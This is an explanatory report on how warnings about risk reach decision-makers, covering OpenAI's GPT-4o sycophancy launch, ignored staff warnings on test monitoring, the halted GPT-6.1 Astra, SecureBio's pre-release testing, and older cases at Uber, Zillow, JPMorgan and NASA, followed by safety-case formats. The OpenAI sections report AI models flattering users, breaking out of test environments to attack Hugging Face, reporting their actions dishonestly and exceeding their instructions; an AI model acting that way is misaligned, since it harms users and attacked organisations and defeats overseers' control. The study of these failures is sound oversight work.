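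OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, explains how the company's checks missed the model's sycophancy. Before deciding to launch, staff had several kinds of evidence, including an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

| Evidence | Result for the update | What it could reveal about sycophancy |
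|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of abilities and behaviour | Generally good | Little, because no launch test tracked it |
| Safety tests | Good enough for the user trial to go ahead | Little, because they mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version | Little, because people may like flattery |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Possibly a lot, but the experts had no number for it |

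OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. But the launch process did not yet include research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot.

The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

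The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving, and staff changed its standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An approval paper that listed the result for each change would therefore have reported only favorable results.

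### A vague remark beside precise figures

Suppose 80% of ratings for the old version were positive and 82% for the new one, with 50,000 ratings for each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points, so an executive could be confident that users rate the new version higher. But the interval accounts only for sampling error, so it can't show whether the increase came from better answers or from more flattery. A larger trial would narrow the interval but still wouldn't separate the two causes.

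In this case, the update scored well with users partly because it was sycophantic. If people enjoy flattery, a more sycophantic model will do better in a test of what people enjoy. The experts' doubts and the users' approval may therefore have been reactions to the same behaviour, although they would have looked like separate points against and for the update.

"Felt slightly off" gives no size, uncertainty range or consequence for the problem. An approver can't tell whether the chatbot uses too many exclamation marks or might encourage someone to stop taking medication. After a vibe check like this one, someone still has to work out what the problem is and how often it occurs.

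The testers could have written 200 messages in which a user proposes something unwise, and counted how often each version of the model approved. If the old version approved 10 times and the new one 30 times, the Wilson intervals would be about 3% to 9% and 11% to 21%. The approver would then have had comparable figures for how much users liked the update and how often it endorsed bad ideas. Waiting a few days to run this test would have been better than either launching or rejecting the update on the evidence available.

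This remedy works only if someone suspects sycophancy in particular. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Staff later gave reporters a somewhat different account.

### What staff knew and who decided

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. It reports that OpenAI narrowed many candidate updates to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in an A/B test, users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

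The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss "this problem of sycophancy".

If that is right, some people were calling the problem sycophancy before the launch, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that testers had not explicitly flagged it. Both could be true if the team discussed sycophancy in its own channel but gave decision-makers only a milder remark about tone. The decision-makers would then not have seen the word "sycophancy", which would have told them what to worry about. Alternatively, they may have known about the discussion, and the company's account may understate how much they knew.

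Neither account identifies who made the decision. OpenAI writes only that "we decided to launch". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but do not say that Turley gave the final approval. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed the approval process, the person accountable and the threshold for release among its open questions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework names a decision-maker for risks of catastrophic harm, but flattery was not such a risk.

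Two earlier warnings followed a similar course. In March, users sent puzzling emails to Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders about conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. That month, OpenAI and MIT researchers published a study of ChatGPT's emotional effects, part of which followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes.

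OpenAI's safety researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea made no progress for months. The criticism was reasonable, since people who already felt worse may have used ChatGPT more. But a reminder is easy to add and remove, so it needs much weaker evidence than withdrawing a product. The researchers' hesitation also shows that even when a finding is public, there may be nobody arguing for it when a company decides what to build.

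The rollback was also a decision to deploy. OpenAI went back to its late March version, GG, which it described as more balanced. Yet Altman had said that the "last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. It accepted some sycophancy in return for a more capable model, which may have been reasonable. By then the company knew what the problem was, so a vague report does not explain the decision.

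OpenAI promised to change the process. It would:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even without a precise measure;
- add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release;
- explain the known limitations of even small updates.

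The first promise is the most useful to an approver because it stops a good score from automatically outweighing an unmeasured doubt. Outsiders could not easily check any of the promises. Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

### Two employees who warned about monitoring

In a second case, the warning seems to have been much clearer. Two OpenAI employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and they emailed top executives. Reporters saw the messages and described them in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.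 Months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's story, includes the company's response. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said that the company was committed to safety, took every report and concern seriously, and had internal channels for raising them. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised that it had to improve faster. His statement does not contradict the employees' account of the emails, and a company can take a concern seriously and still decide against it.

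A reporting channel also doesn't guarantee that a warning reaches someone who can act. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at a security non-profit, told the newspaper that the group reported a flaw in OpenAI's software through the official programme and got no answer. The report reached the right engineers only after Wardle contacted acquaintances at the company. Warnings from staff may get through more easily than those from outsiders, but the two employees said that colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company either set them aside or acted very slowly.

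The executives' reply is the best evidence that they overruled the warning, because it shows that they had received it and gives a reason for going ahead. However, the reason was about the schedule, and the reported parts of the emails do not show how dangerous the executives thought the models were. If they underestimated the models, as the chief scientist said OpenAI had done with the one that broke into Hugging Face, they would have seen limited monitoring as a minor gap.

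The two explanations are compatible, because the employees were warning about missing evidence. They could not say that a model had, for example, a 5% chance of breaking out, because their complaint was that nobody was watching closely enough to know. An executive who overrules such a warning accepts a risk of unknown size and gives up a chance to measure it.

It is also unclear from the coverage who answered the emails and whether the warning reached the person who would approve the launch. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. An approver who later read good test results might not have known that two colleagues had questioned how the company ran the tests.

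### Where the two warnings failed

The table below applies the five points of failure to both cases. The entries are judgements based on incomplete evidence, especially for the emails, whose full text is not public.

| Point of failure | GPT-4o update | Warning about monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measures the risk | Yes: no launch test tracked sycophancy | Yes: thin monitoring was the complaint |
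| Someone measures it but doesn't pass it on | No sign of this | No sign of this |
| The message drops what matters | Probably: "slightly off" named no harm | Unclear |
| The approver misreads it | Yes: OpenAI says it misjudged users' approval | Possibly: executives may have underestimated the models |
| The approver understands and overrules it | Partly: they knew of the doubts but perhaps not what was behind them | Probably, as far as the lack of monitoring is concerned |

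Both failures began with something that OpenAI did not measure. A better approval paper might have changed the GPT-4o decision, because the people deciding had to compare a percentage with the testers' feeling, which the testers could have expressed as a percentage too. In the other case, the two employees seem to have made their point plainly enough, and a clearer chart would not have moved the release date. That case needed someone with the authority to stop the tests and no stake in the schedule.

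The second case also shows a limit of approval papers, because the harm happened during testing, before anyone had a finished model to approve. A company that asks for approval only at launch has no paper for the decision that mattered here, whether to run the tests without better monitoring.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a launch that OpenAI stopped

Launches that companies cancel after a warning are studied less, partly because no accident follows. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor at reporting its actions honestly and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks,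 and that it sometimes went ahead using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain explained to the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The bar involves a trade-off. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes a statement in which Jain described looking for a line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. A model that asked permission before every step would never exceed its instructions, but few customers would want it.

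For this warning, unlike the one about GPT-4o, the researchers had test results showing that the new model was worse than the old one. Deception had also become a higher priority at OpenAI. In May 2025, the company wrote that it had mostly used its deception tests to track progress, and promised to start treating deception as a reason to block a launch. Less than 17 months later, deception was one of two stated reasons for stopping a launch. This fits the promise, although other things could explain the decision equally well.

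OpenAI was under unusual outside pressure at the time. It had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet the US president the day after the announcement, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Another incident would have been very damaging, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to be cautious in this case.

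Stopping the launch also had drawbacks. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson thinks the decision was right but that no private company should make such decisions, because its competitors have strong reasons to launch anyway. This objection would still apply if the approver had a perfect briefing paper.

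Stopping a launch can't prove that the warning was correct. Nobody will find out how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done, just as an executive who stopped all 40 flagged updates in the invented example would never have learned that 36 of them would have gone well. News outlets described OpenAI's decision differently. Zeff wrote that the company was "scrapping" the release, while an Associated Press story carried by NPR called it a delay. OpenAI said it would use the same underlying model for later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, so for customers the result was much like a delay for repairs.

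After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also built a test to measure a previously unmeasured risk, that a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an older model without its usual safeguards did so 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did so in 0% of cases.

This is much better than having no figure, but an approver could easily read too much into the zero. If the test had 100 tasks, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A test modelled on one incident may also miss other kinds of misbehaviour. Jackson notes that on the day OpenAI confirmed it would hold back GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct,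 and an approver who saw only one would have a poor idea of the risk.

### A model changed before its release

Some warnings lead developers to change a product without stopping its launch. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate classifiers to screen for biological misuse. In a test with the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request in the test.

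The danger to the public was smaller than this may suggest, because every version with full safeguards had refused the requests. The change restored a second layer of protection in case the first failed. The case is still a good example of a warning that worked, because SecureBio could name the fault, OpenAI could repair it without giving up the launch, and the same test could check the repair.

The timing probably helped too. OpenAI received the preliminary findings 18 days before the release and SecureBio's final report only four days before. If OpenAI had first learned of the missing refusals from the final report, it would have had to rush a fix, delay the release, or launch without one layer of protection.

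## Reports on model failures in transport, property and banking

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's launches comes from the company or its staff. Some older failures in other industries left fuller records because accident investigators, courts and legislators could demand internal documents. These cases have the same bias as the OpenAI ones, since people investigated them only after something went wrong. Uber's self-driving programme in 2018 and Zillow's home-buying business in 2021 used learned systems. JPMorgan's trading loss in 2012 and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 did not, but their records show unusually well how a risk figure reached the people in charge.

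### Uber's test cars in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Five days earlier, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, had sent an 890-word warning to the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*.

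Miller wrote in an email that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the backup driver's behaviour or the technology. Smart Cities Dive reports that Miller put the rate at one collision every 15,000 miles and said drivers had to take control every one to three miles. Miller also listed incidents that Uber had not promptly investigated, including a car driving on the sidewalk. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that Miller wanted a second employee back in each car, and MyJoyOnline reports advice to cut the fleet by up to 85%.

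This warning was much more useful than "slightly off" because it included a rate, a cause and a remedy. Uber was celebrating its mileage at the time. According to company documents that CityLab (2018) mentions, its cars had driven two million miles by December 2017, the second million faster than the first. But at Miller's rate, a million miles would include about 67 collisions.

Two million miles without a death would not have shown that the cars were safe either. By the calculation used for the triage model's severe failures, that record would be compatible with up to about one death every 670,000 miles. The average on US roads was about one every 90 million miles.

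The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It gave the probable cause as the backup driver's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

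The NTSB also blamed Uber's oversight. The unit had no safety division and no dedicated risk manager, so the head of operations also assessed risk. Cameras filmed the backup drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and mostly after someone had reported a possible violation. In 11 months they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy. Nobody could tell from that count how common phone use was, although the company could have found out from video it already had.

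The unit had also weakened several safeguards, each for a reason that made some sense on its own.

| Safeguard | What Uber did | Uber's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Volvo's own emergency braking | Switched it off during self-driving | Possible interference between radars |
| Hard braking by Uber's software | Delayed it by a second, and did not use it just to soften a crash | False alarms, and time for the driver to take over |
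| Second employee in the car | Removed in autumn 2017 | A new tablet simplified the work, and Uber could run more cars |

All three changes made the remaining driver more important. Suppose a driver, a second employee and an automatic brake each independently miss 10% of emergencies. The three safeguards together would miss about one emergency in 1,000, while a driver alone would miss one in ten. An approver who considered each change separately might never see that the risk of missing an emergency had grown a hundredfold.

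One fault in Uber's software was that it had no provision for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers and drivers told investigators that they met them routinely. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash and classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly.

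It is unclear whether executives overruled Miller. Gizmodo reports that they had only five days to respond and that Miller was about to leave for another job. The stronger evidence concerns the earlier decision to use one driver. Some employees thought this was unsafe because the driver now had to log problems while watching the road. One engineer compared this to looking at a phone 10 to 15% of the time.

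A November 2018 investigation by Business Insider, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, describes pressure to give Uber's new chief executive a smooth demonstration ride in a self-driving car. It also describes a target of one "bad experience" per ride for a later public event. Two days after a document set that target, engineers announced by email that they were switching off emergency manoeuvres for safety reasons, since sudden braking could endanger other traffic. Business Insider later reported that Uber's leaders had played down the investigation in front of staff. Uber conceded, however, that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If a company judges its software by how far the cars go without human help, drivers may hesitate to take over.

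### Zillow's home-buying business in 2021

Zillow, a US property website, started buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. An algorithm and a team of pricing analysts set the offers. The business needed accurate forecasts of what each home would sell for several months later. On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it was closing the business and cutting about a quarter of its workforce.

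Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that "our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021). On the earnings call, executives said they had aimed for a result within 2 percentage points of break-even (Zillow Group, 2021). The result had swung from a gain of 5.76% to an expected loss of 5% to 7%.

Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth (Zillow Group, 2021). It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so it was exposed to any fall in prices.

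Barton's remark about volatility makes sense if the errors were not independent. Suppose forecasts for single homes are typically wrong by 10%. If the errors are independent, the average error over 9,680 homes will be only about 0.1%, and a target of 2 points looks easy to meet. But if the whole market cools and every home sells for 5% less than forecast, the average error is 5% however many homes the company buys. A test on past sales from a period of steadily rising prices would reveal the independent errors but not the error shared by every home when the market cools.

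An algorithm that prices homes accurately in tests can do worse on the homes a company ends up buying. If two homes are worth $400,000 each and the algorithm offers $380,000 for the first and $420,000 for the second, its offers are right on average, but only the second owner is likely to accept.

Zillow's claim that its forecasts were to blame is in dispute. Two weeks before making it, the company had paused purchases, citing shortages of labour and builders (Fortune, 2021). Investors later sued, alleging that purchasing managers had raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% under "Project Ketchup", a programme to catch up with competitors, according to court rulings attached to an appeal by Zillow Group (2026). The number of homes bought more than doubled in a quarter, and Zillow attributed the increase to better pricing models and strong demand.

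Raising the algorithm's offers can turn a profit into a loss even when its forecasts are correct. In an invented example, the algorithm offers $400,000 for a home that will bring in $408,000 after costs, a gain of 2%. A manager raises the offer by 7% to $428,000, and the company loses $20,000, or 4.7%. A board that saw only the loss could not tell whether the algorithm had failed or the manager had overpaid.

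Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed the manual increases until after the period the lawsuit covers. That suggests the increases were real, but not that they caused most of the losses. The rulings concern whether investors could sue as a group, so they did not settle what executives knew.

A competitor's results cast some doubt on the idea that nobody could have forecast prices. Redfin's chief executive said the company began lowering its offers in March 2021 because it expected the market to slow, and that its third-quarter sales averaged 101.1% of the forecast price (RealTrends, 2021). But Redfin sold only 388 homes that quarter, and its chief executive had a strong incentive to contrast the company favorably with its rival.

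A trial might have answered some of these questions. A judge had scheduled one for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, but Zillow agreed to a $212.5 million settlement in October 2026 (Bishop, 2026, GeekWire). If the court approves the settlement, the case will not go to a jury.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model in 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. In 2012 its London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank's *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force* and a US Senate subcommittee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, both from 2013, reconstruct what happened from internal emails and interviews.

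Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated share of days. If the 95% one-day VaR is $66 million, the bank should expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20, which is 12 or 13 days a year. VaR doesn't show how much more, so a portfolio that loses $70 million on each of its bad days can have the same VaR as one that occasionally loses $2 billion.

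In January 2012 the office's growing positions pushed both its own VaR and that of the whole bank over their limits. Staff asked Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, to raise the bank's limit temporarily from $125 million to $140 million, explaining that a new model would soon reduce the office's VaR by nearly half. Dimon approved the request by email. The bank began using the new model at the end of the month, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders' positions had not become any safer.

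Part of the reduction probably came from a spreadsheet error. The model's developer meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended calculation gives 10/105, or 9.5%, while the spreadsheet's gives 10/210, or 4.8%. This made every movement look half as large as it was, and so made the portfolio look half as volatile. The new model also differed from the old one in other ways, so the error may not explain the whole reduction.

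The bank's model review group was formally independent, but the office that wanted the lower figure controlled much of the evidence it reviewed. According to the task force, the group felt pressure to finish quickly, relied largely on tests that the office had supplied, and knew that staff copied data by hand between spreadsheets. The group approved the model nine months after US regulators had issued guidance that called for effective challenge.

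Senior managers had other signs of danger. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. A different measure, designed to capture extreme losses over a year, projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion. One of the office's risk officers dismissed the results as "garbage". The projection was very close to the actual loss, although one good forecast doesn't prove the measure was reliable.

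On 13 April the bank reported an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office. On 10 May it went back to the old model and corrected this to $129 million. Anyone who had seen figures from both models in January would have known to ask whether the portfolio or the model had changed. Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer knew that a new model was coming, but they seem to have accepted it as an improvement.

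### The Challenger estimates in 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in a joint of one booster rocket. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

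Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Earlier rocket flights gave some support to the engineers' figure, since 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that 1 in 100 was possible with special care. NASA officials had argued that the shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people, which treats the need for a safe vehicle as evidence that the vehicle is safe.

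The shuttle's record at the time was too short to tell whether the engineers or the managers were right. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which is compatible with any failure rate up to about 12%. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights. By the time the shuttle was retired in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and two had ended in a loss, about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

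Feynman suggested that the managers had either exaggerated their figure to reassure the government and keep its money, or believed it, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers. The first explanation fits economists' models of cheap talk, and the second is closer to uncertainty absorption.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed with both in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which drew on years of research using NASA's records and interviews. Vaughan had expected to find that managers knowingly broke the rules, but concluded that they had mostly followed them. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers analysed the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. After several safe flights, they came to treat damage that the design was never meant to allow as normal, a process Vaughan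 called the normalisation of deviance.

Feynman's account implies that an approver should talk directly to the engineers. If Vaughan is right, this may not be enough, because the engineers had signed the same documents and would have said that some damage was acceptable. Feynman better explains the gap between the two estimates, while Vaughan better explains why NASA kept flying with damaged seals. The accounts overlap, since Feynman also noticed the habit of treating earlier successes as proof of safety.

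On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the booster joints had flown. The air was 36°F at lift-off. NASA managers questioned the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers after a private discussion. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he had been asked to quantify his concerns and could not.

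The data could have supported Boisjoly better than they did. The discussion centred on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the comparison after the accident, but the pattern is strong. The officials who gave the final approval heard none of the discussion and did not know that the engineers had objected.

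### The four cases by point of failure

Some of the entries below depend on allegations or on incomplete records, above all for Zillow.

| Point of failure | Uber, 2018 | Zillow, 2021 | JPMorgan, 2012 | Challenger, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody measures the risk | Yes: supervisors rarely checked whether drivers watched the road | Partly: executives had not expected such volatile errors | No: other measures showed the danger | Partly: no shuttle had flown in such cold |
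| Someone measures it but doesn't pass it on | Possibly: drivers' experience of jaywalkers did not shape the software | Alleged: investors did not hear about the raised offers | Unclear how far the $6.3 billion projection travelled | Yes: the final approvers did not hear the objection |
| The message drops what matters | Yes, when the message was miles driven | Alleged: Zillow credited its models for the growth | Yes: the new model halved the figure | Yes: the discussion left out undamaged flights |
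| The approver misreads it | Unclear | Unclear | Probably: managers took a new model for an improvement | Yes: managers took past success as proof |
| The approver understands and overrules it | Possibly, over the second employee | Unclear | Partly: managers let staff exceed limits | Yes, at Thiokol |

In each of the four cases, the warning failed at more than one point. At NASA, telling the final approvers about the objection would probably have stopped the launch, as the commission believed. At Uber, even if executives had fully understood Miller's email, the unit had no dedicated safety manager to follow it up, only a head of operations with no experience in safety management.

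### What applies to learned systems

A team that builds a machine learning model could easily repeat JPMorgan's mistake, because it often chooses how to test the model. Suppose the triage model's error rate falls from 4% to 2% in the same month that the team adopts new test cases. The model may have improved, or the new cases may be easier. Running the old and new versions of the model on both sets of cases would help show which explanation is right, and an approver can ask for this without understanding either set.

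The Uber and Zillow cases both show that testing a model alone can miss risks in how people use it. Uber's software depended on a driver who wasn't watching, and Zillow's managers allegedly changed the algorithm's outputs before acting on them. If a hospital tests its triage model but then lets busy nurses skip some of their checks, the test doesn't cover the way the model will be used.

The engineering lessons of the older cases apply less well to machine learning. Thiokol's engineers had a physical reason to fear the cold, because rubber stiffens, and a careful reader of JPMorgan's spreadsheet could have found the wrong divisor. A learned system may have no single faulty line to correct. Uber's engineers could add a rule that pedestrians sometimes jaywalk, but they could not look up why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle.

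A learned system is far cheaper to test than a rocket. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, more than twice as many as the shuttle made. The hospital can rule out the same rate of severe failures in an afternoon with 300 old patient records. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 records with no severe failures, so an executive who reads such a figure in an approval paper should ask where it came from.

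Model errors are also easier to detect after launch in trading than in triage. JPMorgan's traders could compare each day's loss with the VaR, and on 10 April 2012 they lost about $400 million, six times the new model's VaR. If a hospital wrongly sends a patient home because of the triage model's error, the patient may go to another hospital, and the first hospital may never find out.

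## Formats proposed for an approval paper

Safety engineers and AI researchers have proposed formats that give an approver the argument for a launch, or an estimate of the harm it could do, instead of a headline score.

### Safety cases

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each rests on a piece of evidence. The hospital's might begin with "The triage model is acceptably safe at our clinics". One smaller claim would be that the model almost never sends home a patient with a life-threatening condition, and the evidence would be the 1,000 test cases without a severe failure. Reviewers then look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. "The testers used only typed notes" is a defeater if half the clinics dictate theirs. The hospital can test the model on dictated notes, keep it out of the clinics that use them, or openly accept the doubt.

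An approver who reads such an argument can see how the team got from 1,000 cases to "acceptably safe", reasoning that staff leave out when they report only their conclusion.

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, and in Britain new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one before approval. Sujan and colleagues (2016) report that high-hazard industries accept safety cases, but that critics blame them for a "tick-box" approach. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) found little serious research on whether they make anything safer. Most of the evidence is accounts of individual projects and interviews with practitioners. Habli and colleagues add that few safety activities have better evidence, because their effects are hard to measure. The hospital therefore can't know whether its testers would do more good by writing a safety case or by spending the same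 weeks on dictated notes.

A safety case can also give people false reassurance. In September 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The judge who led the official review describes its safety case in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The manufacturers took four years to produce it and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had not helped to write it, and few knew it existed.

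Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them short and plain, having operators help write them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them don't start by assuming safety. The officials might have learned more from a single line giving the number of open risks than from the conclusion.

### A summary for executives

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, consider how to present a safety case to an executive who must make a go or no-go decision and may have little technical background. They propose a diagram that separately shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and a numerical confidence in the overall claim. Agreement counts as high only if people with different incentives, such as regulators, have thoroughly reviewed the case.

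A "sentencing statement" may accompany the diagram. In it, the evaluator states in the first person whether they think the system satisfies the claim, which doubts they explored, and what evidence could prove their judgment wrong. The last part may be the most useful, because writing it requires the evaluator to think about how the system might fail.

The fourth rating can be low even for a careful argument. Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of a safety case on cyberattacks, which claims that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline within seven days. Monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, and staff then have five days to update the safety case and one more to switch the system off. For each of these three claims, someone must judge how strongly the evidence supports it and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They must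 also judge whether the three claims together are enough to establish the main claim, which makes seven judgements in total.

If all seven components must hold and they are independent, the overall confidence is their product. With the same confidence p in each, 95% overall requires

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

For seven components to give 95% certainty overall, each must be 99.3% certain. Adding the doubts gives nearly the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%. Seven components at 90% would give only 48% overall. The worked example uses invented inputs ranging from 60% to 90%, and the result is 17%. A complete safety case has many more than seven components, so each would have to be even more certain.

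One reason Barrett and colleagues distrust the absolute figure is that the components may not be independent, since the same team and budget could affect monitoring, updating and shutdown. If each of the seven components is 95% certain, the overall confidence is 70% when they are independent, 95% when they all hold or fail together, and 65% when no two ever fail at once. An approver who saw only "70%" would not know how much it depended on assuming independence.

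The calculation also penalises thoroughness. If a team at 95% adds an eighth component that is 98% certain, its confidence drops to 93%, while a team that never thought of the eighth can still report 95%. Multiplying also understates the value of a backup. If two independent safeguards each have an 80% chance of working and either would be enough, patients are protected 96% of the time, but multiplying the chances as if both were necessary gives 64%. The inputs are also often guesses about future events.

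Following the method's inventors, they advise using the numbers for comparisons. In the example, settling a doubt about monitoring would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while settling one about shutdown would raise it only to 20%. This comparison could help an approver decide what staff should investigate during a delay, even if all three figures are wrong.

The 17% measures how well the argument supports the claim that the system is safe. An executive could easily read it as the chance that the system is safe, but a system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is weak. An approval paper would probably do better to name the weakest component of the argument than to print the multiplied figure.

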